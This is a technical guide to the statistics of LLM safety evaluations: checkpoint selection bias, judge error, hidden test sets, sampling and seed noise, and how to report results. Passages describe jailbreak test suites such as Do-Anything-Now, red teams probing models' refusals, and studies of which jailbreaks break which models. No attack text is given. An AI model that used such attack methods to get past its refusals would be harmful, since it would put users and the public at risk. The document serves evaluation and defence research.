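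Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true unsafe rate of 10%, and the judge misses harmful answers that open with a warning. One checkpoint opens half of its harmful answers this way, so its measured rate is 5% and the developer chooses it. The same judge measures about 5% again on new prompts, which seems to confirm the choice, but a judge that also caught the harmful answers with warnings would measure 10%.

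The problem is worse if the judge also labels the preference pairs or supplies the reward, because training can then make the model produce more of the answers that the judge misjudges. The restoration experiment by Latif and colleagues has this weakness, since the same Claude model scored the answers in training and in the final test. Their method lowered VibeThinker's measured unsafe rate, but they acknowledge that whether an independent judge would also find gains is an open question.

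Ideally, one model supplies the reward, another judges the selection set and a third judges the report set. If only two are available, one can supply the reward and judge the selection set, while the other judges only the report set. The report-set judge should come from a different developer where possible, although different judges can still share errors. People therefore need to check a sample of answers from each model in the comparison, including answers the judge labeled safe, since any harm it missed would be among them.

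Changing judges can also shift every score. The developer can separate this shift from the effect of the new prompts by running both judges on the report set:

| Prompts | Judge | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Selection set | Selection judge | 5% |
| Report set | Selection judge | 6% |
| Report set | Reporting judge | 9% |

In this invented example, changing the prompts accounts for one point of the increase and changing the judge accounts for three. The same reporting judge needs to score both developers' models, or readers could mistake the three points for a difference in safety.

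### How repeated scoring wears out a hidden set

A hidden evaluation set becomes less useful as developers score models on it, even if nobody sees the prompts. Each score gives developers a little information about the prompts, and if they use the scores to decide what to try next, they will gradually fit the model to that set.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how selecting on test scores can inflate them in a competition to predict hidden yes-or-no labels. An entrant submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 random submissions, a normal approximation gives the combined entry a score of about 57%, although it would score about 50% on any other labels.

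Their remedy, the Ladder, limits what each submission reveals. For an unsafe rate, it would work like this:

1. The host scores the new model on the hidden set.
2. If the model beats the entrant's previous best by more than a fixed margin, the host publishes the new score, rounded.
3. Otherwise, the host shows the previous best again.

Because the Ladder doesn't report small changes in the score, the entrant would learn nothing useful from most of the random guesses in the attack. Going from 10 to 1,000 submissions makes an ordinary leaderboard's error ten times as large in the worst case, but raises the Ladder's guaranteed limit on the error by less than 50%.

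A second version sets the margin automatically, based on how much the new model's results differ from the best model's on each prompt. Suppose the best model gives 90 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts, and the new one differs from it on 30 prompts. The margin is then about $\sqrt{30}\approx5.5$ answers. If the new model gives 80 unsafe answers, the host publishes 8.0%, but if it gives 86, the host still shows 9.0% because the improvement of 4 answers is smaller than the margin.

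Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic, but it held up well against their attack. The Ladder is weaker when one company has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also tracks only one score, so a safety leaderboard would need a separate limit on over-refusal.

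Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a reusable holdout, which compares a public set with a hidden one. Applied to unsafe rates, with a threshold of four points, it would work as follows:

1. The host scores the model on both sets.
2. If the two rates differ by less than about four points, the host returns the public rate. The developer learns only that this rate is roughly right.
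3. If they differ by more, the host returns the hidden rate with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the host stops answering.

The host also adds noise to the threshold, so that the developer can't work out the hidden rate from where the answers change.

To show the danger of an ordinary holdout set, Dwork and colleagues generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and put half the examples in a holdout set. They picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. When they used the reusable holdout instead, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy.

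The formal guarantee needs far more data than safety benchmarks have. For 100 scores, a tolerance of five points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, their theorem requires about 5.5 million hidden examples. They used looser settings in the experiment and say the proof's values aren't meant to be used directly. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) adds that the number of failed checks can grow at most with the square of the holdout's size. A four-point threshold is also too coarse for many safety comparisons, because a model with a public rate of 6% and a hidden rate of 9% would pass.

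In practice, hidden sets may lose reliability with repeated use more slowly than in the worst case. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a real competition with 1,785 usable submissions. They suggest that people who only check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are already doing roughly what the Ladder does. The Ladder and the reusable holdout are most useful to an organisation that hosts a test for many developers. For a single comparison, scoring the report set once is simpler and safer.

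### Tülu 3's development and unseen tests

The Tülu 3 team split its tests into a development suite, which guided its decisions, and an unseen suite, which it didn't look at until the models were finished.

| Skill | Development | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | Deepmind Mathematics |
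| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Instruction following | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | HarmBench, XSTest, WildGuardTest, JailbreakTrigger, Do-Anything-Now, WildJailbreakTest | None |

Using different benchmarks is stricter than splitting one benchmark in half, and it revealed problems that a split would have hidden. DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 31.5% to 42.0%, but its score on Deepmind Mathematics only from 32.3% to 33.0%. Lambert and colleagues trace part of this gap to formatting, because the models had learned to write answers in LaTeX, which suits MATH but caused problems for the software that reads answers on Deepmind Mathematics.

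All six safety tests are in the development suite, and the team says it has no unseen safety evaluation. The tests are also close to the training data. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix each supplied 50,000 prompts for SFT, and related prompts appear in two of the tests. WildGuard, a classifier from the same research project as WildGuardMix, judges all six.

The finished 8-billion-parameter model's safety score of 85.5% is therefore a development score. Removing the safety data lowered the SFT model's score from 93.1% to 74.7%, so the data clearly had an effect, but it is unknown how much of that effect carries over to unfamiliar attacks. The team chose the final checkpoint using MATH and IFEval, so that choice probably added little selection bias. The many earlier decisions about data and methods are a bigger concern, because the development scores guided them.

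The safety average also gives too much credit for refusing. Four of the six tests measure only whether the model refuses harmful requests. XSTest has 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, so a model that refuses everything scores 44% on it. That model's average over the six tests would be 82% to 89%, depending on how you weight the harmless part of WildJailbreakTest. This is about the same as the finished model's score.

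### AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts

AILuminate, the safety benchmark from MLCommons, has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts for official results in each language, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users* page. The practice prompts are meant to help developers improve their systems, while MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* says the private ones "help prevent overfitting systems to the test". A developer can use the practice prompts for training or selection and leave the private ones for reporting, as long as it keeps its own training and selection prompts apart.

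The rules for developers also prevent some misleading claims:

- MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* treats a system as a different one after any change that affects how it works from end to end. A company can't test one model with a strict safety filter and then apply the result to the same model without it.
- MLCommons prescribes a name for each version of the test. The Offline Practice Test is for repeated in-house use, so a developer can't present a practice result as an official one.

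For the v1.0 launch, MLCommons chose the vendors itself and worked with each one to pick a cutting-edge model and a cheaper one. It also let sponsors choose whether to appear in the public results. It was still writing its policy for later submissions, so a developer planning to submit should check how many versions a company can now put through the official test and whether it can see a score before deciding to publish, since both affect selection bias.

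AILuminate's judge combines several open safety classifiers that MLCommons fine-tuned. Combining them should reduce the effect of any one classifier's mistakes. But if a developer used the same open classifiers to label its preference pairs, those labels may still share some errors with the judge, and keeping the test prompts hidden wouldn't remove them.

Papers that mention AILuminate may have used only its public prompts. MLCommons has released a demo set of 1,200 prompts from the practice test. Latif and colleagues used 1,200 AILuminate prompts, probably the same ones, and describe the grades they calculated as unofficial.

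### A minimal safety suite

A report set for safety needs at least plain harmful requests, adversarial versions of harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful.

Plain harmful requests show whether preference tuning has removed ordinary refusals, but only adversarial requests show whether the model still refuses when a user tries to get around them. Do-Anything-Now puts HarmBench requests inside jailbreak templates, so Tülu 3's scores on the two tests are a useful comparison. Between SFT and the finished 8-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate fell from 98.4% to 94.7% on HarmBench and from 88.3% to 62.0% on Do-Anything-Now.

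Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones show whether a model over-refuses. Some should be plain, like the question about killing a Python process, and others should put a harmless request inside an attack template. Without the templated prompts, a model could do well on the whole suite by refusing every role-play.

| Fault in the model | Plain harmful | Adversarial harmful | Harmless look-alikes |
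|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning removed its refusals | Many unsafe answers | Many unsafe answers | Few refusals |
| It recognises only plain wording | Few unsafe answers | Many unsafe answers | Few refusals |
| It reacts to alarming words | Few unsafe answers | Depends on the wording | Refuses the plain ones |
| It refuses every role-play | Few unsafe answers | Few unsafe answers | Refuses the templated ones |

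The developer should report results for each group separately, because an average can hide any of these faults. The smaller the difference the comparison has to detect, the more prompts each group needs.

In Jailbreak v0.5, a draft extension of AILuminate, MLCommons measures how far each system's safety falls from its baseline under attack. The drop needs to appear beside the unsafe rates. A model whose unsafe rate rises from 40% to 45% loses less safety than one whose rate rises from 2% to 12%, but the second model is much safer.

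### Hidden prompts, public prompts and their costs

Outsiders can't check hidden prompts for mistakes. Suppose 15 of 500 "harmful" prompts are harmless, and the judge counts any helpful answer to them as unsafe. A model that answers all 15 will have an unsafe rate three percentage points higher than if it had refused them. That could easily decide a close comparison in favour of a model that refuses too much.

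The host can have independent reviewers read a random sample of the hidden prompts and publish the error rate they find. Readers can use that rate to judge how small a difference to take seriously, though it doesn't correct individual mistakes. Publishing the prompts once the set is retired would let developers check the items their models failed.

Hidden prompts can also leak through testing. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the prompts there, and the developer could keep a copy. A written agreement not to store them helps, as does running the model on the evaluator's own machines. With either safeguard, developers can still learn about the set from their scores, so the evaluator also has to limit how often each developer can use it.

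Anyone can inspect public prompts, but they end up in training data, sometimes by accident, so they are usually replaced regularly. New prompts may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the host should run a few unchanged models on both sets. If one of those models gives unsafe responses to 8% of the old prompts and 11% of the new ones, the new set is harder for that model. A developer's model with a 10% unsafe rate on the new set may then be no worse than one with 8% on the old set. AILuminate v1.0 grades systems against reference models, which could partly correct for such changes in difficulty.

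Two developers comparing their models can get most of the benefits of both approaches without a host. Each writes half of the report set in secret and publishes a hash of the file before training begins. After both have frozen their checkpoints, they exchange prompts, run both models on the full set and publish everything. The hashes show that neither side changed its prompts after seeing the other's model. Either developer could still write prompts that suit its own model, so they should also report the results separately for each half.

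## Measuring the noise from prompts, sampling, judges and training seeds

Scoring the chosen checkpoint on an untouched report set removes selection bias, but the score would still change if the developer repeated the training and evaluation. New prompts could be harder. The model could answer the same prompt differently, and another judge could label the same answer differently. A second training run on the same data would produce a slightly different model. These four sources of noise need separate estimates because reducing one often leaves the others unchanged.

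| Source | How to estimate it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Compare scores across prompts | More prompts, and testing both models on the same ones |
| Sampling | Get several answers to each prompt from the same model | Averaging over those answers |
| Judge | Have people label a sample of answers, and add a second judge | Correcting for known error rates, or averaging over judges |
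| Training seed | Train several times, changing only the seed | Averaging over those runs |

### Paired errors on 500 shared prompts

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 500 harmful prompts once. A gives 40 unsafe answers and B gives 55, so their unsafe rates are 8% and 11%, a difference of 3 percentage points. Both models give unsafe answers to 30 of the prompts.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out two ways to calculate the standard error of such a difference. The unpaired version treats the rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts:

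$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.08\times0.92}{500}+\frac{0.11\times0.89}{500}}\approx1.85\text{ points}$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, so it runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points. It includes zero, so the two models could be equally safe.

The paired version subtracts one model's score from the other's on each prompt. The result is zero on the 30 prompts where both models fail and on the 435 where neither does. Only A fails on 10 prompts, and only B fails on 25:

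$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{(10+25)/500-0.03^2}{500}}\approx1.18\text{ points}$$

The interval is now 0.7 to 5.3 points, which excludes zero. The models differ on 35 prompts, split 25 to 10. If each of those prompts were a fair coin toss between A and B, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.7% of the time.

Pairing helps because the difficulty of each prompt, which both models share, cancels out. It only requires developers to keep the label for every prompt. A reader with only the two published rates can't calculate the paired error, but Wang (2025) offers a rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Across many benchmarks, the paired error of a difference was usually about the same as the error of one model's own score. Here the single-model errors are 1.2 points for A and 1.4 for B. Wang's benchmarks all have right and wrong answers, so the rule may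 not hold for unsafe rates.

Both formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Safety prompts often aren't, because a benchmark may put the same request inside several attack templates. The clustered version adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the models on prompt $i$, $\bar d$ is the average difference, and $c$ indexes the groups. If the 500 prompts were 50 requests, each written in ten templates, and differences on the same request had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1+9\times0.2}\approx1.67$, to about 2.0 points. The 3-point difference would then no longer be convincing. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three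 times the ordinary one.

The number of prompts can be settled before testing. To detect a true difference $\delta$ 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, developers need about

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{v}{\delta^2}$$

prompts, where $v$ is the variance of the prompt-by-prompt differences. With the example's value of 0.069, a 3-point difference needs about 600 prompts and a 1.5-point difference about 2,400. Miller's own illustration, with a larger variance, gives 969 for a 3-point difference.

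Comparing more than two models also raises the chance of a false alarm. Five equally safe models make ten pairs, and if the ten tests were independent, at least one would look significant at the 5% threshold 40% of the time. The simplest correction divides that threshold by the number of pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired and clustered errors to any number of models.

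### Different answers to the same prompt

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt under 20 settings, which combined four temperatures with five sampling seeds. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label varied across settings for 18–28% of the prompts, depending on the model.

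That range overstates how erratic the models are. One unusual answer in 20 is enough to count as a change, and some changes are only between a refusal and partial help. With two labels instead of three, the average across models fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial help counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal. Stability also varied with the subject of the request. For the Llama model, 89% of copyright requests and 22% of hacking requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed.

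An unsafe rate averages over prompts, so much of this instability cancels out. Suppose a model always refuses 400 of 500 prompts and gives an unsafe answer to each of the other 100 half the time. Its unsafe rate is 10%. With $K$ answers to each of $n$ prompts, the variance of the measured rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{prompt}}+\frac{V_{\text{sampling}}}{K}\right)$$

In this example, $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.04 and $V_{\text{sampling}}$ is 0.05. One answer per prompt gives a standard error of 1.34 points, and five answers reduce it to 1.0. Even with unlimited answers per prompt, the standard error would be 0.89 points, because the choice of prompts still adds variance.

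For the same total number of answers, using more prompts reduces the standard error more than sampling repeated answers to each prompt. With 2,500 different prompts and one answer to each, the standard error would be 0.6 points, compared with 1.0 for 500 prompts and five answers to each. Repeated answers are worthwhile when good prompts are scarce, which is common in safety testing. Three to five answers per prompt is then reasonable at ordinary temperatures.

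To estimate $V_{\text{sampling}}$, a developer can calculate the variance of the scores within each prompt and average these variances across prompts. Some teams instead run the whole benchmark a few times and compare the totals, which is far less precise. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five answers each, the estimate from totals had about 500 times the variance of the within-prompt estimate.

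Averaging works especially well together with pairing. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang puts the typical standard error of a difference at 6 points without either, 4 points with pairing alone and 1 to 2 points with both.

Larsen recommends more samples at higher temperatures, based on how often a few answers give the same majority label as the full set. At temperature 1.0, a single answer from the Llama model matched the majority of five 90.3% of the time, and three answers matched it 94.8% of the time. But a majority label is the wrong target for an unsafe rate, because it counts a prompt that produces two harmful answers in five as zero instead of 0.4. Those harmful answers matter because users can ask again. Among the prompts that ever got full compliance, the median needed only about two attempts.

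The test should use the temperature that users will get. Miller advises against lowering it to steady the score. If a model chooses between two short answers and gives the unsafe one 60% of the time, at temperature zero it gives that answer every time. This removes the noise within each prompt but makes average scores differ more between prompts. In one of Miller's examples, it triples the variance that averaging over answers can't remove.

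### Judge error

A judge's mistakes can shift a score by the same amount no matter how many prompts the developer uses. Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 answers. They agreed on 89.1%, but the Llama judge found full compliance in 5.6% of answers and the Claude judge in 8.3%. That gap, on identical answers, is almost as large as the one between A and B in the earlier example. Claude found full compliance in 940 answers that Llama labelled as refusals, and the reverse happened six times.

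A judge can also label the same answer differently each time it sees it. When the Qwen 2.5 model gave two identical answers, the Claude judge labeled them differently 3.6% of the time, probably in part because the judge ran at a non-zero temperature.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that researchers developed for medical screening tests. Let $s$ be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If the true unsafe rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

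$$p=s\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\theta=\frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose people check a sample of answers and find that the judge catches 80% of the harmful ones and flags 2% of the harmless ones. Correcting for these errors changes A's measured rate from 8% to $(0.08-0.02)/(0.80-0.02)\approx7.7\%$ and B's from 11% to 11.5%. The gap widens from 3.0 to 3.8 points, but its standard error grows in the same proportion, so the evidence for a difference is no stronger.

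The judge's error rates may also differ between the two models. If it catches 80% of B's harmful answers but only 60% of A's, perhaps because A's are more polite, A's corrected rate is $(0.08-0.02)/0.58\approx10.3\%$. In that case, most of the difference between the models came from the judge's errors. The developer should therefore estimate $s$ and $f$ separately for each model.

The human labels add uncertainty of their own. For one model, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

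$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people have labelled. With 100 of each, the standard error of A's rate is 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 if the developer ignores judge error. Splitting the labels 160 to 40 reduces it to 2.1, because most answers are harmless and false alarms among them matter more. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first and using it to choose the split.

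A single agreement figure can be misleading. If 94% of answers are safe, a judge that calls everything safe is right 94% of the time. Agreement measured on a small sample is also imprecise. Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SHARD*, compared their judge with people on 50 pairs of answers and found 81.6% agreement on which was more harmful. With so few pairs, the true figure could be from roughly 70% to 90%. They also ran two other judges, which supported their results.

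A confidence interval that ignores judge error can be useless. In experiments from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), uncorrected 90% intervals for win rates never contained the true value when the judge was badly biased. More data makes this worse because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used three judges to score 141 answers to AILuminate prompts. Differences between the judges' average scores accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Using three judges with three versions of their instructions reduced the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded the study. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences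 between judges accounted for over 94% of the variance on MT-Bench at the default settings.

These percentages exaggerate the problem for a comparison, because a judge's strictness changes the difference between two models only if it is stricter with one than with the other. Messing's analysis doesn't measure that bias separately. Two developers can estimate it roughly by calculating the difference between A and B under two or three judges. If the difference is 3.0 points under one judge and 0.5 under another, they need human labels before drawing a conclusion.

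### Training seeds

Estimating seed noise requires retraining the model, so researchers often skip it. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) estimated it for supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on harmless instruction data, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and measured the share of 440 harmful requests that each trained model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the Llama model after four epochs, that share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

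Five normal draws typically span about 2.3 standard deviations, so a nine-point range suggests a standard deviation of nearly four points. That estimate is probably too high for a typical case because it comes from the widest spread in the study and includes some sampling noise.

The best evidence on seeds for models that went through both SFT and DPO comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). The study used three base models for each of 25 pretraining datasets, or "data recipes", and the three differed only in their pretraining seed. Every base model went through the same SFT, which included safety examples, and the same DPO, with two post-training seeds that changed only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models of 1 billion parameters each.

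Each model answered each of 3,212 prompts 20 times. The prompts were harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. A model's vulnerability on a prompt was the share of its coherent answers that were not refusals. Chang, Kuo and colleagues corrected for sampling noise, then calculated how closely two models' vulnerabilities matched across prompts.

| What differs between the two models | Average correlation |
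|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and data recipe | 0.779 |

Two models from the same base model were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, but two from separate pretraining runs on the same data matched about as poorly as models trained on different data. Fixing the seed didn't help much. Models from a repeat of one pretraining run with its original seed had an average correlation of only 0.844 with models from the other runs of that seed, because small differences in GPU arithmetic build up during training.

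A correlation of 0.984 may suggest that post-training seeds hardly matter, but correlation ignores the overall level. If one seed makes a model slightly more vulnerable on every prompt, the pattern stays the same and the average goes up. The average vulnerability did vary with the seed:

| Source of differences in the average | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
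| Base model, within a recipe | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

The intervals are wide, so the order of the three is uncertain. A single model's average estimated its recipe's long-run average with a standard error of 3.44 points, and using three base models reduced that to 1.99. If the 3.44 points divide in the same proportions as the table, post-training seeds alone contribute about 2 points. This figure is approximate because the researchers corrected the percentages for judge error but not the 3.44. When they compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time.

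Rankings of attacks were even less stable. Part of the prompt set combined requests with 91 attack templates. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs with different post-training seeds, and in 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so some of these changes are sampling noise. A comparison is still unfair if a red team (people who look for ways around a model's safeguards) develops its attacks on A's model and then uses them on both, because those attacks are likely to suit A's weaknesses better than B's. The team should use a fixed, varied set of attacks or spend equal effort searching for each model's weaknesses.

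The judge in this study overstated average vulnerability, putting it at 52.8%, which a human audit lowered to 27.8%. The main pattern doesn't depend on the judge, since the researchers' own labels of 1,200 answers also showed a closer match between models that shared a base model. However, all the models are small and from one family, and non-refusal is only a rough guide to harm. The seeds also changed SFT and DPO together, so the 19% doesn't measure DPO alone.

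### Adding seed noise to the comparison

Training seeds can shift many prompts together, so adding prompts doesn't average out their effect. Suppose the unsafe rates of A and B each vary by a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run. With $R$ runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{1.18^2+\frac{2^2+2^2}{R}}$$

With one run each, the error is about 3.1 points, and the interval around the 3.0-point difference is −3.0 to 9.0. With five runs each and the same average difference, the error is 1.7 and the interval is −0.4 to 6.4. The paired test shows that checkpoint A is safer than checkpoint B on prompts like these, but not that A's method produces safer models. Even five runs each don't quite establish that, because the interval still includes zero.

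Here is the standard error, in points, for other numbers of runs and prompts:

| Runs of each method | 500 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

With a single run, increasing the prompts from 500 to 2,000 barely reduces the standard error. Three runs on 500 prompts give a smaller standard error than one run on 2,000. Distinguishing a 3-point difference from zero requires a standard error of about 1.5 or less, which takes five runs with 2,000 prompts or ten runs with 500.

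Developers can estimate the standard deviation across training seeds from the unsafe rates of their own runs, all scored on the same prompts. Each run has to use the same rule for choosing a checkpoint, and the report should give the average over runs, not the best one. The spread between runs includes some sampling noise that the paired error already counts, so combining the two slightly overstates the total error unless developers average several answers per prompt.

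A few runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. If five runs of each method show a pooled standard deviation of 2 points, the true value could be from about 1.4 to 3.8. The confidence interval for the difference between the methods should use a multiplier of about 2.3 instead of 1.96. Three runs of each method are enough to reveal a serious problem, and five are a sensible minimum for a claim about methods.

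### When retraining is unaffordable

The remedy that takes the least compute is to repeat only the preference tuning, starting from the same SFT model each time. In the earlier 8-billion-parameter example, one epoch of DPO took about 4.4 GPU-hours, so five runs would take about 22 GPU-hours per method. A developer with enough compute to search over 18 settings usually has enough for this too.

For much larger models, a developer could measure seed noise on a smaller model and use that figure, labelled as an assumption. The figure may not transfer, since Lu and colleagues found similar refusal losses across repeated DPO runs, but Zbib and colleagues found very different over-refusal rates. Checkpoints from a single run can't replace runs with different seeds, because they share most of their training.

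Alternatively, without any extra training, the developer can calculate how large the seed noise can be before the result stops being significant. In the 500-prompt example, the 3-point difference remains significant only if the standard deviation across seeds is below about 0.7 points. Evidence from 1-billion-parameter models suggests it is around 2 points, so the developer has little basis for a claim about the method.

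The claim then has to match what the developer repeated:

| What the developer tested | What the result can support |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint per method, with one judge | Checkpoint A is safer than checkpoint B on these kinds of prompts, according to this judge |
| The same checkpoints, with human labels to correct the judge | Checkpoint A is safer than checkpoint B on these kinds of prompts |
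| Several preference-tuning runs from one SFT model | Method A produces safer models than method B from this starting point |
| Several runs from each of several base models | Method A tends to produce safer models than method B, for base models like these |

A customer who will use those exact weights needs only the narrowest claims, and the paired error of 1.18 points is the right one for that purpose, provided the judge is sound. A researcher choosing a method for the next model needs one of the last two claims. A claim about which attack works best also applies only to the checkpoint that the red team tested, unless the team repeats the attacks on models from other training runs.

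## Writing the report and checking someone else's

Readers can match a claim to its evidence only if the report describes what the developer trained, chose and repeated. These details fit on about a page. Published standards require some of them, but none of those described below requires the number of candidates the developer chose from. Without that number, readers can't tell how much of the chosen candidate's score may be due to luck.

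### What a report has to state

Each of these items lets a reader catch a particular error:

| Item | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint, and whether it is the released one | The score belongs to a model nobody can use |
| Reference model, with its own scores | Preference tuning gets the credit for a better starting point |
| Training budget | One run stopped near its peak and the other well before or after |
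| Tuning budget | A longer search looks like a better method |
| Number of candidates | Luck in the best score looks like quality |
| Selection rule and its date | The developer settled on a rule after seeing the scores |
| Selection set and report set | The published score is the one that decided the choice |
| Judges and their error rates | A stricter judge looks like a less safe model |
| Training seeds | One lucky run stands for a whole method |
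| Intervals | Noise looks like a difference |
| Over-refusal rate | Refusing more looks like being safer |
| Scores along the run | The result depends on one favourable stopping point |

A hash of the weights identifies the checkpoint of an open model, and the nearest equivalent for a closed model is a dated version name that customers can select. The report should also list the system prompt, the sampling settings and any safety filter, because these can change the scores even when the weights stay the same.

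The number of candidates should include checkpoints from abandoned runs if anyone looked at their scores, because stopping a run when its unsafe rate looks bad is also a way of choosing between checkpoints.

A selection rule is of little use unless readers can tell when the developer wrote it. If the developer publishes a hash of the rule before training, it can keep the text secret from rivals and later reveal it to prove that the rule existed before training began.

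### An invented report

Here is how a developer might fill in the list for a single released model:

> We release step 600 of our fourth run. The scores for this model come from those weights, with no system prompt or safety filter, at temperature 0.7. The file's hash is on the download page. The reference model is a public 8-billion-parameter model after two epochs of SFT. On the report set, its unsafe rate is 4.1% and its over-refusal rate is 7.2%. Each DPO run lasted one epoch of 100,000 pairs, which is 781 steps and about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. We tried six settings with one run each and scored four checkpoints per run, giving 24 candidates. On 2 March, before training, we published a hash of our selection rule. Among checkpoints with unsafe and over-refusal rates of at most 8%, we take the one with the highest length-controlled win rate against the reference model. The selection set has 500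 harmful, 500 harmless and 500 ordinary prompts. The report set has 1,000 harmful, 500 harmless and 800 ordinary prompts, from different sources and attack templates. We scored the report set in one session on 20 March. The released model has an unsafe rate of 7.0% (95% interval 5.4% to 8.6%), an over-refusal rate of 6.0% (3.9% to 8.1%) and a win rate of 60.0% (56.6% to 63.4%). The unsafe rate on the same answers is 6.6% with the selection judge, which comes from another company. On 200 other answers that people had labelled, the reporting judge flagged 34 of the 40 harmful ones and 3 of the 160 harmless ones. We then repeated the chosen setting with four more training seeds and applied the same rule to each run. The unsafe rates of the five chosen checkpoints on the report set are 7.0%, 5.9%, 8.8%, 6.4% and 9.4%.

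The report would also include the scores along the released run, measured on the selection set:

| Step | Win rate | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54% | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| 400 | 59% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| 600 | 62% | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| 781 | 60% | 8.6% | 5.2% |

Readers can check that the developer followed the rule within this run. Step 200 exceeds the over-refusal limit, step 781 exceeds the unsafe limit, and step 600 has the higher win rate of the two that remain. The scores of the other 20 candidates belong in an appendix, so readers can check the choice between runs too.

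Without a separate report set, the developer would have published an unsafe rate of 5.8% instead of 7.0%. Changing the judge accounts for 0.4 points of the 1.2-point difference, and the rest comes from using new prompts and removing the effect of any luck that helped step 600 during selection. Readers can also use the labelled answers to correct for the judge's mistakes, which lowers the estimate to about 6.2%.

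The report also includes two unfavorable results that the released model's score alone wouldn't show. The reference model was safer, at 4.1%, so preference tuning made this model more helpful but less safe. Two of the five runs exceeded the 8% limit on the report set, so although the released checkpoint passed, the recipe doesn't reliably produce a model that does.

### What existing standards require

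The most detailed reporting standard covers dangerous capabilities, not refusals. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Tests for dangerous capabilities are also a key part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Each criterion earns a full point, half a point or nothing, and the information has to be in the model report itself, so a human baseline that appears only in the original benchmark paper doesn't count.

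STREAM requires developers to say which versions they tested, whether any of them was identical to the one they deployed, and which safeguards were active. To get full marks, developers who tested only other versions must also estimate how much the deployed model's capabilities differ.

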